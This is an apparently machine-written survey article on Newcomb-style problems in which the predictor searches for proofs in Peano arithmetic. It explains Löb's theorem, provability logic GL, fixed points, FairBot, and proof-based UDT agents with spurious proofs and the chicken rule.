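# Newcomb-style problems in which the prediction depends on what the agent's own logic can prove

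## Newcomb's problem and what a formal system can prove about itself

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, an open one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the closed box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is very reliable.

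Most discussions assume the predictor is reliable and give little explanation of why. Since the early 2010s, a small group of logicians and decision theorists has studied versions that specify how the predictor works. The agent is a computer program that reasons in a formal system, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The predictor bases its forecast on a search for a formal proof about what the program will do. Whether the forecast is correct then depends on facts about the formal system, including whether it is consistent. A system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

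### The two standard answers

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has either filled the closed box or left it empty, and the agent's choice cannot change that. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whether that box is full ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 instead of nothing). So causal decision theory advises two-boxing. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* summarizes the critics' argument that the theory is at fault because it supports taking both boxes when taking one is the better choice.

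Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the outcome the agent should expect, given that it takes them. The agent's choice is evidence about the forecast, and so about the contents of the box. Suppose the predictor is right 95 percent of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. An agent that one-boxes should expect 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, while one that two-boxes should expect the sure $1,000 plus a 5 percent chance of the million, or $51,000. An agent following evidential decision theory therefore one-boxes, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

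Some of the disagreement may arise because the story describes the predictor loosely. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the two recommendations presuppose different Bayes nets, that is, different diagrams of how the choice and the prediction depend on each other. Writing the agent and the predictor as programs removes much of that freedom, since the code fixes how the prediction is made. It also raises the question of how much the agent can prove about the code, which the original story did not raise.

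### An agent made of code

The agent is a program A that returns 1 if it one-boxes and 2 if it two-boxes. The world is a second program that contains A, fills the boxes, and pays out. The simplest predictor runs A in advance and fills the closed box if the output is 1. It is trivially accurate because the forecast and the choice are two runs of the same deterministic program.

Simulation stops working once the agent also wants to know what the predictor will do. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) address this difficulty in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which studies programs that read each other's source code. If each program simulates the other, neither ever finishes. They note that their setting is close to Newcomb's problem, because each program's payoff depends on what another program can infer about it. They replace simulation with proof. A program can prove something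 about another program's output without running it, just as a mathematician can prove a fact about all even numbers without listing them.

So let the predictor fill the closed box if and only if PA proves that A returns 1. (Predictors of this type have a literature of their own, on the question of which agents get the million from them.) Write p for the arithmetical statement "A returns 1" and □p for the statement "PA proves p". The closed box is full exactly when □p is true, and the claim that the predictor is right becomes

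p ↔ □p.

This is a claim about PA. It can fail if PA proves p although A two-boxes, in which case PA has proved a falsehood. It can also fail if A one-boxes and PA does not prove it.

Whether PA can prove that the predictor is right depends on the agent, as two simple examples show. If an agent's code just returns 1, PA proves that it returns 1, the predictor finds the proof and fills the box, and PA can prove all of this. If the code just returns 2, PA refutes p, so p is equivalent in PA to ⊥, a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. The predictor would then wrongly fill the box only if PA proved a contradiction, so "the predictor is right" amounts to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. The closed box will in fact be empty, but PA cannot prove that it will be. Barasz and colleagues make the same observation about a program that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. PA does not prove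 "PA does not prove that this program cooperates", but a slightly stronger system does, and they call this distinction essential.

Strengthening the agent's axioms can allow it to prove that the predictor is accurate. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* considers an agent that reasons in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and faces a predictor that reasons in PA. ZFC proves that PA's theorems are true, and the post's lemma is that ZFC proves p ↔ □p for that agent.

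No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues concede this and call their own method a bait-and-switch, because they have concrete programs in mind but prove theorems about idealised agents that act on whether a proof of any length exists. They defend the method by arguing that the main tools have versions that limit proof length, and that the theorems carry over if the limits are large enough. Explicit limits make every argument longer and untidier. The following logic describes the idealised version.

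### How arithmetic describes its own proofs

PA has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, a few axioms about them, and the principle of induction. None of these refers to proofs, but Gödel found a way to code formulas as numbers. Church (2022), in *Provability Logic*, does this with primes. He gives every symbol a number, then encodes a string of symbols as a product of prime powers, in which the first prime's exponent is the first symbol's number, the second prime's exponent is the second symbol's number, and so on. If "0" has number 1 and "=" has number 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so every proof can be given a number in the same way.

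A proof can be checked mechanically by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. PA can represent any such check, which means that there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) for this one. For any particular numbers x and y, PA proves Prf(x, y) if y codes a correct proof of the formula coded by x, and refutes it otherwise. The statement □φ abbreviates "there is a number y such that Prf(⌜φ⌝, y)", where ⌜φ⌝ is the code of φ.

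When a proof of φ exists, PA can confirm it by checking the one number that codes it, and so PA proves □φ. When no proof exists, PA can reject each candidate number individually, but the claim that no number codes a proof of φ covers infinitely many candidates, and PA may be unable to prove it. An agent that reasons in PA can therefore confirm that the predictor's search for a proof succeeds, but has trouble establishing that it fails.

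Self-reference enters through the diagonal lemma. For any property F of numbers that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves

ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

In words, ψ is provably equivalent to the statement that ψ's own code has property F. To construct ψ, let d be the function that takes the code of a formula with one free variable and returns the code of the sentence formed by replacing the variable with the formula's own code. Since d is computable, PA can represent it. Let φ(x) be the formula "d(x) has property F", and let ψ be φ(⌜φ⌝). Then ψ states that d(⌜φ⌝) has property F, and d(⌜φ⌝) is by definition the code of φ(⌜φ⌝), which is ψ.

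The counterpart for programs is Kleene's recursion theorem, which allows a program to use its own source code. Barasz and colleagues informally call both "quining". Quining lets the agent A reason about a world program that contains A without making the definitions circular.

### Gödel's two theorems

Applying the diagonal lemma to the property "PA does not prove the sentence with this code" gives a sentence G such that PA proves G ↔ ¬□G.

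If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, because the proof can be checked within PA. But G implies ¬□G, so PA would prove that too and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to its own unprovability.

PA does not refute G either, on a slightly stronger assumption. Suppose PA proved ¬G. Then it would prove □G, which means "some number codes a proof of G". No number does, and PA can prove this for each number separately. PA would then prove that some number has a certain property, and also prove that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number. Logicians call a theory that never does this ω-consistent. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if PA is ω-consistent, there is a sentence that it neither proves nor refutes.

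The second incompleteness theorem is that PA, if consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥, the formal statement of PA's consistency. Both incompleteness theorems also hold for every extension of PA whose axioms a program can recognise. Adding "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom therefore gives a system that proves PA's consistency but still cannot prove its own.

### Löb's theorem

The quickest proof of the second theorem uses Löb's theorem, which matters more for agents than either of Gödel's. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether the opposite of G, a sentence H such that PA proves H ↔ □H, is provable. The answer was not obvious, since H would be true if provable and false if not. Martin Löb answered three years later, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts the exchange. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. Since PA proves □H → H, it also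 proves H.

The proof needs three facts about □, which logicians now call the derivability conditions:

- (D1) If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- (D2) PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (D3) PA proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because PA can check any proof that exists. D2 expresses inside PA that proofs can be chained together, and D3 is D1 formalized inside PA. Now suppose that PA proves □A → A.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ (□B → A). Informally, B is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then A".
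2. Take the left-to-right half of that equivalence and apply D1. PA proves □(B → (□B → A)).
3. Apply D2 twice to distribute the box. PA proves □B → (□□B → □A).
4. By D3, PA proves □B → □□B. With step 3 this gives □B → □A.
5. By assumption PA proves □A → A. With step 4 this gives □B → A.
6. The formula □B → A is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1. So PA proves B.
7. By D1, PA proves □B. With step 5, PA proves A.

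The assumption does its work in step 5, and everything before that holds for any sentence A whatever.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥. So a consistent PA does not prove ¬□⊥.

Nearly everyone assumes that PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. If so, every statement of the form "if PA proves A, then A" is true. The theorem is surprising because PA can prove such a statement only when A is already a theorem of PA.

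The statement that the predictor is right about the agent, p ↔ □p, includes □p → p. If PA proves the equivalence, then by Löb's theorem it also proves p, that the agent one-boxes. Conversely, if PA proves p, it proves □p, and so the whole equivalence. PA therefore proves that the predictor is right about the agent exactly when it already proves that the agent one-boxes. A human reader of the story can start from the predictor's reliability and work out which choice pays, but this argument is not available in the same way within PA.

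Löb's theorem can also help an agent. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates with its own copy, although mutual defection also looks self-consistent. If C is the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, the program's definition gives □C → C, and C follows by Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. Two differently written FairBots also cooperate. Let C₁ state that the first cooperates with the second, and C₂ that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves □C₁ → C₂ and □C₂ → C₁, hence □(C₁ ∧ C₂) → (C₁ ∧ C₂), and C₁ ∧ C₂ follows by Löb's theorem. Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to the theorem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) because, as he explains in MIRI's *New report*, it shows in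 basic form the self-reference that arises when an algorithm's own output is part of the world it reasons about.

### The logic GL

Working with codes and derivability conditions each time would be tedious. Gödel–Löb provability logic, GL for short, keeps only what matters. Its formulas consist of sentence letters p, q and so on, the contradiction ⊥, the usual connectives, and □. Its axioms are

- all propositional tautologies,
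- □(A → B) → (□A → □B),
- □(□A → A) → □A.

The last axiom is Löb's theorem, stated inside the system. The first of the two rules lets one infer B from A and A → B, and the second lets one infer □A from a theorem A. Church lists □A → □□A as a further axiom, but it is redundant, because one can derive it by applying the Löb axiom to A ∧ □A.

GL does not contain □A → A, and adding it would make the system inconsistent. The instance □⊥ → ⊥ would become a theorem, so necessitation would give □(□⊥ → ⊥). The Löb axiom would then give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow from □⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥. Logics of knowledge usually do include □A → A, read as the principle that whatever one knows is true, so the box in GL is a poor stand-in for "the agent knows".

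Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL includes every law of provability that PA can prove. His completeness theorem states that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic and reading □ as "PA proves". The forward direction is routine, because the axioms and rules of GL are facts already established about PA. For the converse, Solovay took a formula that GL does not prove and constructed sentences of arithmetic for its letters such that PA does not prove the result.

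GL is more practical to work with than PA because an algorithm can decide what GL proves, while no algorithm can decide in general what PA proves. Deciding what GL proves is hard in the worst case (PSPACE-complete), but there is a fast method for formulas without sentence letters, as the GreaterWrong wiki page *Provability logic* notes. Two of the people behind the FairBot paper wrote a program that computes what such agents do against one another and used it to check the paper's results.

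Solovay's theorem covers all replacements of a formula's letters together, so PA may prove a particular instance of a formula that GL does not prove. A formula without letters has nothing to replace, so GL proves it exactly when PA does. A more serious restriction is that GL has no quantifiers. Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no reasonable set of axioms captures the laws of provability once the language includes "for all" and "there is". GL therefore can't be used to calculate the behavior of, for example, an agent whose rule quantifies over all possible opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Dick de Jongh and others that GL is equally exact for a wide range of arithmetical theories, not only PA, when □ is read as provability in the theory in question.

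### Solving self-referential definitions

An agent's definition is circular if the agent bases its choice on what PA proves about that choice. The definitions of a predictor and an agent are also circular if each acts on proofs about the other. In 1975, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved a theorem about GL that removes this circularity.

Let F(p) be a formula in which every occurrence of p is inside a box. The fixed-point theorem states that there is a formula H, without the letter p, such that GL proves H ↔ F(H). The theorem also states that H is unique, in the sense that GL proves H ↔ H′ for any other solution H′. An algorithm can find H from F.

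The condition on boxes is necessary. Without a box, an equation can have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or many, as with p ↔ p, which every sentence solves. When p refers to itself only through provability, the equation has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

Gödel's sentence G is the standard example. It solves p ↔ ¬□p, and the algorithm returns ¬□⊥. So PA proves that G is equivalent to the consistency of PA, and all sentences of the form "this sentence is unprovable" are equivalent to one another. The same equation, read as a decision rule, describes a contrarian agent that one-boxes if and only if PA does not prove that it one-boxes. PA is consistent, so ¬□⊥ is true and the agent one-boxes. But PA cannot prove that the agent one-boxes, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets nothing.

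The fixed-point theorem extends to several equations at once, as *A primer on provability logic* explains, so one can solve a whole decision problem by finding the agent's actions, the predictor's forecast and the payoffs together. Uniqueness also extends from modal formulas to arithmetical sentences. If PA proves that the statement "A returns 1" satisfies the equation, then PA proves that statement equivalent to the modal solution, whatever else the source code contains. *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes how to read the formulas off the source code of the agent and of the world and then apply the theorem. For the programs that Barasz and colleagues study, the solution contains no sentence letters, so formulas built only from ⊥, □ and connectives describe what the programs do.

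### The linear model

An easy way to calculate with such arrangements uses worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each world, ⊥ is false and the connectives work as usual. The formula □φ is true at world n if φ is true at every lower-numbered world. No world has a number lower than 0, so every formula of the form □φ is true at world 0.

Every formula that begins with □ is true at world 0, because no worlds lie below it, so □⊥ is true there. At worlds 1, 2 and 3, □⊥ is false, because each has world 0 below it and ⊥ is true nowhere. Its negation, ¬□⊥, is therefore false at world 0 and true from world 1 on. The formula □¬□⊥ is true at world 0 but false at worlds 1, 2 and 3, because all three have world 0 below them, where ¬□⊥ is false. The formula □□⊥ is true at world 0 and also at world 1, because the only world below world 1 is world 0, where □⊥ is true. It is false from world 2 on, because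 □⊥ is false at world 1.

| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ (PA is inconsistent) | true | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ (PA is consistent) | false | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ (PA proves its own consistency) | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ (PA proves its own inconsistency) | true | true | false | false |

GL proves a formula without sentence letters if and only if the formula is true at every world. The rows for □⊥ and □¬□⊥ agree at every world, so GL proves □¬□⊥ ↔ □⊥, and so does PA. This is the second incompleteness theorem again, this time proved in PA itself. By the same calculation, any formula of the form □¬□A is true at world 0 and, because □A is always true there, false at every other world. So if PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence is unprovable in PA. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot prove, for any choice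 by any agent, that the predictor's search will find no proof of that choice.

A single line of worlds is enough for formulas without sentence letters. The general models for GL are finite trees in which each world has access to some of the others, and □φ is true at a world if φ is true at all the worlds it has access to. Krister Segerberg showed in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world in all such trees. Give a world rank 0 if it has access to nothing, and otherwise a rank one higher than the highest rank it has access to. A world of rank 3 then has access to worlds of ranks 2, 1 and 0 and to nothing of rank 3 or above. Without sentence letters, the same formulas are true at any two worlds of the same rank, so merging those worlds turns the tree into a line. This fails for formulas with letters, since p might be true on one branch and q on another. In *Provability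 and Interpretability Logics with Restricted Realizations*, Icard and Joosten (2012) obtain the logic of linear frames in a related way, by restricting which arithmetical sentences may replace the letters. Several natural restrictions produce this logic.

The line of worlds also helps explain the fixed-point theorem. If p occurs only inside boxes, its value at world n depends only on the worlds below n, so one can fill in the row from left to right, with each value determined by the earlier ones. If p occurred outside a box, its value at world n would depend on itself. Take an agent that one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it two-boxes, p ↔ □¬p. At world 0, □¬p is true because there are no worlds below, so p is true. At world 1 and every later world, p is false because ¬p fails at world 0. □⊥ has the same value as p at every world, so it is the solution.

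### High worlds and stronger systems

PA is inconsistent at world 0, and at world 1 it is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. None of the numbered worlds is the actual one. A formula's actual truth value is the value it has at all high enough worlds.

Such a value always exists. The formula □φ is true at world 0 and stays true until φ has failed at some lower world, after which □φ is false at every later world. Each box can therefore delay the point where a formula settles by at most one world, so a formula with boxes nested at most d deep has a constant value from world d onward. This value is also the formula's actual truth value. The formula ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front, is false at worlds below n and true from n onward. If φ is true from world d onward, then ¬□ᵈ⊥ → φ is true at every world, so GL proves it, and so does PA. Since PA is sound, this conditional is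 true. Soundness also makes ¬□ᵈ⊥ true, because a sound PA does not prove a contradiction, or prove that it proves one, and so on. Therefore φ is true. If φ is false from world d onward, the same argument applies to ¬φ.

The formulas ¬□ⁿ⊥ also define the stronger systems that recur in this subject. PA+n is PA with the extra axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥. PA+1 adds the assumption that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the assumption that PA+1 is consistent, because PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥. PA+n proves φ if and only if PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ. That conditional is true at every world below n, so PA+n proves φ if and only if φ is true at all worlds n and above. A statement provable in PA must hold at every world, including those where PA is inconsistent, and each further consistency axiom removes the lowest remaining world from this requirement.

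The predictor is right about the agent whose code just returns 2 if ¬□⊥ holds. That formula fails only at world 0, so PA+1 proves the predictor right but PA does not. The paper by Barasz and colleagues has a case that needs PA+2. Their program PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. Suppose the opponent always cooperates. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, so PrudentBot's choice depends on whether PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against the program that always defects. The opponent never defects, so PA+1 proves this only if PA+1 is inconsistent, which is written □□⊥. The table shows that formula true at worlds 0 and 1 and false afterwards, so PrudentBot defects, and PA+2 is the first system in the sequence that proves that it does.

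Proving the outcome for the agent with the rule p ↔ □¬p also requires PA+2. The rule's solution is □⊥, which is false at high worlds, so the agent two-boxes, and PA+1 proves that it does. The predictor fills the closed box if □p holds, which for this agent is □□⊥. This is also false at high worlds, so the box is empty and the agent collects $1,000. PA+1 cannot prove that the box is empty, because at world 1 it is full.

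## Agents that choose by searching for proofs

The agents described so far follow fixed rules and ignore the payoffs. A program whose code just returns 1 gets the million from a predictor that runs it in advance, but it would also return 1 in a problem where that action paid nothing. A decision theory should supply a single program that reads a problem's description and works out which action pays the most.

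Around 2011, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov built a program that chooses by searching for proofs. They wanted a precise model of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed in 2009. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes Dai's version as an agent that considers each policy it might follow, conditions on the statement that its algorithm always follows that policy, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Slepnev and Nesov's program looks for proofs instead of conditioning.

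### The world program and the agent program

The model again consists of an agent program A and a world program U, both deterministic, an arrangement that Slepnev first set out in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. U returns the payoff, and A has the source code of both programs. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem simply runs the agent, U is

```
U:
  if A() = 1, put 1,000,000 in the closed box; otherwise put in 0
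  if A() = 1, return the contents of the closed box
  otherwise return the contents of the closed box plus 1,000
```

The first line is the predictor's forecast and the other two are the agent's actual choice. The simplest proof-based agent is

```
A:
  for each action a:
    search for a PA proof of "A() = a → U() = u", for some number u
  return the action with the highest u found
```

The agent searches for proofs instead of simply replacing every call to A in U with a constant and seeing what U returns, because substitution fails when U contains an unlabeled copy of the agent. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against such a copy. Replacing A with "cooperate" or "defect" gives a world in which the copy faces a program that always takes that action, and the copy does best by defecting in either case. An agent that reasons by substitution therefore defects against its own copy.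 A proof-based agent can prove that the two programs return the same output, so it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

The weakness of this approach is that the arrow in "A() = a → U() = u" is ordinary logical implication, which makes a conditional true whenever its "if" part is false. A deterministic program has only one output, so if A returns 1, "A() = 2" is logically impossible, and a conditional about what would happen if A returned 2 is called a counterpossible. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) treats proof search as one way to make sense of such conditionals, alongside a method based on graphical models. But once PA proves A() ≠ 2, it also proves "A() = 2 → U() = u" for every number u. These proofs are called spurious. They are valid, but the conditionals they prove hold only because the agent does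 not take the action, so they give no information about the utility the action would produce.

### The five-and-ten problem

Spurious proofs can make an agent choose badly even when no predictor is present. In the five-and-ten problem an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give this version, in which U returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10:

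```
A:
  search for proofs of "(A() = 5 → U() = x) ∧ (A() = 10 → U() = y)",
    with x and y taken from 0, 5 and 10
  if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
  otherwise return 10
```

One would expect the search to find nothing with x > y, so that the agent takes the $10 by default. In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5. Let P be the sentence

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) ∧ (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

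1. Suppose that PA proves P. Then the agent's search finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0.
2. Since 5 > 0, the agent returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the left half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the right half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. Steps 1 to 4 only trace what the two programs do, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
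7. The search finds the proof, and the agent returns 5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. P is true because the agent takes the $5. A longer search would not help, since it would find the same proof.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is slightly rigged, because it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it does not. Benson-Tilsen studies a more even-handed agent. For each action a, it tries a list of possible payoffs in order and keeps the first payoff u for which "A() = a → U() = u" is provable. It then takes the action whose kept payoff is highest. Suppose the list for the $5 bill begins with 5 and the list for the $10 bill begins with 0. The following argument then works in PA.

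1. "A() = 5 → U() = 5" is provable, and the agent tries 5 first, so it keeps 5 for the $5 bill.
2. Suppose that PA proves A() = 5. Then PA proves A() ≠ 10, and so it proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0".
3. The agent tries 0 first for the $10 bill, so it keeps 0.
4. The agent takes the $5. So PA proves □(A() = 5) → A() = 5.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() = 5.

Steps 1 and 3 depend on the search order. A proof must exist, the agent must reach it before it reaches a proof of some other payoff, and PA must be able to prove that the agent does so. Benson-Tilsen points out that if the steps worked for any order, one could swap the two bills and prove A() = 10 as well, which would make PA inconsistent.

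A natural response is to search through short proofs first. This works in the simple five-and-ten problem, because the proofs that $5 pays 5 and $10 pays 10 follow almost directly from the code of U, but the method is fragile. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger of spurious proofs and constructs an agent that a malicious proof searcher can manipulate. In his example, U pays 5 if the agent returns 1 and 10 otherwise. The agent checks a proof from a separate program Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action *a* pays *u* while not taking *a* pays at most *u*, the agent takes *a*.

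Let X be the sentence "returning 1 yields 5, and not returning 1 yields at most 5", and let Q search for a proof of X. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, the agent accepts it and returns 1, and X is true. PA can prove this implication, so X is provable by Löb's theorem, and the agent gets 5. The agent relied only on valid proofs from Q, so guaranteeing validity is not enough to make a proof searcher safe to use.

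Slepnev adds that the same thing can happen without malice. If the branch of U that returns 10 contains a long computation, the direct proof that this branch is better has to work through it. The spurious proof can ignore the computation and stays about as short as before, so a searcher that prefers short proofs may find it first. If the slow branch returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice for the same bad reason.

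### Length limits and random errors

According to a reply under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, the first proof-based agents had no oracle and searched for proofs up to a fixed length. Slepnev, Nesov and others on a decision-theory mailing list looked for conditions under which such an agent would find the intended proofs. Slepnev was dissatisfied with the length limit because it is an arbitrary constant that cannot be derived from the world program. Removing the limit does not help, because the agent may then first find a spurious proof of a conditional, act on it, and make the conditional's "if" part false. Another proposal was to distrust a conditional if its shortest proof goes through the denial of its "if" part. But proof length is an unreliable test, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes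 a case where a related idea fails.

Another suggestion was to keep the agent uncertain of its action. A commenter on Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) proposed that the agent reason as if there were a small chance that a program acting at random had replaced it. Every action then has a positive probability, so the agent can compare expected payoffs conditional on each action without dividing by zero.

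Slepnev objected that Newcomb's problem calls A twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. Suppose that each call has an independent 1 percent chance of being replaced by a coin flip. If the agent normally one-boxes, the predictor fills the closed box with probability 99.5 percent, whatever the agent actually chooses. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $995,000 and two-boxing $996,000. If the agent normally two-boxes, the figures are $5,000 and $6,000. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead either way, which is the causal decision theorist's answer. The agent one-boxes if the same coin flip always replaces both calls together, but this amounts to telling the agent where its copies are, which a proof-based agent is supposed to work out for itself.

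Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that uncertainty solves the problem. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still apply the Löbian argument to that case. If the agent is uncertain whether its hardware will work correctly, its conditionals are well defined but not necessarily reasonable. Their example is an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would have to be malfunctioning to do so. If that is its only reason for going left, something is wrong with its reasoning.

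### The oracle and the chicken rule

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* removes the length limit and adds a rule to block spurious proofs. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether a given program ever stops. To find out whether a sentence is provable in PA, the agent asks the oracle whether a program that searches through every PA proof for that sentence would stop. The question is not circular, because the search program does not call the oracle, although the sentence may be about programs that do. Lemma 1 below requires PA to prove only one fact about the oracle, that it always gives the same answer to the same question.

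The agent is

```
A:
  1. for each action a:
       if PA proves "A() ≠ a", return a at once
  2. for each action a:
       find a number u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
       if there is none, stop without choosing
  3. return the action with the highest u found in step 2
```

Step 1 is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent immediately takes it, which makes the theorem false. Nesov had worked out the rule some months earlier, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", and saw that it gave a much cleaner result with an oracle. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012) calls the same device the diagonal method.

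If PA is sound, the agent never acts on this rule. The rule ensures that PA cannot refute "A() = a" for any available action a, so PA cannot prove two different payoffs for the same action.

Slepnev proves that this agent one-boxes when the predictor simply runs it.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.

The proof of this uses the code of U but not the code of A. If A() = 1, the closed box is full and U returns its contents. If A() = 2, the closed box is empty and U returns the $1,000.

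**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.

Suppose that PA also proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would give A() = 1 → 42 = 1,000,000, so PA would prove A() ≠ 1. In step 1, the agent would find that proof and return 1, unless it had already found a proof of A() ≠ 2 and returned 2. Either way, PA would have proved a false statement, which a sound system cannot do, so PA does not prove A() = 1 → U() = 42. The same argument works for action 2.

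The agent therefore gets past step 1, finds payoffs of 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, and takes only the closed box. A program that just returns 1 would do as well here, but Slepnev's agent also handles the five-and-ten problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy with the same code. However, Slepnev instructs the agent to "break down and cry" if step 2 finds no proof, and it is easy to write a world program for which that happens.

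PA does not prove that the agent one-boxes. If it did, it would also prove A() ≠ 2, and the chicken rule would make the agent return 2. A person analyzing the agent can prove that it one-boxes by using a stronger system such as ZFC. That proof does not trigger the rule, because the agent searches only for proofs in PA. One reader missed this distinction and argued that the proof must be unsound, since any system able to carry it out would trigger the rule.

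### Why consistency is not enough

Slepnev first wrote that playing chicken would make the system inconsistent, but corrected the post after a reader pointed out that the system would only be unsound. The difference depends on the order in which step 1 checks the actions.

Suppose the agent checks action 1 before action 2. If PA proves A() ≠ 1, then by D1 it also proves that A() ≠ 1 is provable. From the code of A, PA can then prove that the first check succeeds and that A() = 1, so PA is inconsistent. Now suppose PA proves A() ≠ 2 and the agent returns 2. To prove A() = 2, PA would have to prove every step of the run, including that the check of action 1 found no proof. But if PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence is unprovable in PA. PA can therefore prove the false statement A() ≠ 2 and remain consistent.

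In the linear model, the agent at each world finds a proof of a sentence if that sentence holds at every lower world.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves A() ≠ 1 | true | false | false | false |
| PA proves A() ≠ 2 | true | true | false | false |
| Action taken | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Step that decides | chicken rule | chicken rule | payoffs | payoffs |

At world 0 everything is provable, so the agent returns the action it checks first. At world 1, A() ≠ 2 counts as provable because the agent returned 1 at world 0, so the agent returns 2. From world 2 on, the agent has taken each action at some lower world, so neither check succeeds and it chooses by payoff. The agent one-boxes, and PA+2 is the first system in the sequence that proves that it does. With n actions, step 1 determines the agent's action at the first n worlds.

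An agent that reasons in PA plus the axiom □⊥, which states that PA is inconsistent, actually behaves as the agent does at world 1. The extended system is consistent if PA is, but its extra axiom is false. It proves its own inconsistency, and hence that it proves every sentence, including A() ≠ 1. It therefore proves that the agent returns 1 at the first check, and so that A() ≠ 2. The real agent finds no proof of A() ≠ 1, because the system is consistent and proves A() = 1. The agent does find the proof of A() ≠ 2, so it takes both boxes regardless of the payoffs and gets $1,000.

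Soundness is a stronger assumption than the argument requires, however. For two actions, the consistency of PA+1 is enough. The formula ¬□□⊥ expresses this consistency and holds from world 2 on.

### The agent as a formula

That weaker assumption appears in a version from early 2012 that has no programs or oracle. The agent is a formula of arithmetic whose value is either C or D, built with the diagonal lemma so that it can refer to itself. If PA proves that the agent will choose one of these, it chooses the other, which is called playing chicken. Otherwise, it chooses C if PA proves that C is the best strategy, and D if not. If PA+1 is consistent, the agent never plays chicken, and it picks the better of two options with fixed payoffs. It also cooperates with itself in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. Because the definition treats C and D differently, cooperation needs a separate proof when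 the two letters swap roles, and it holds there too.

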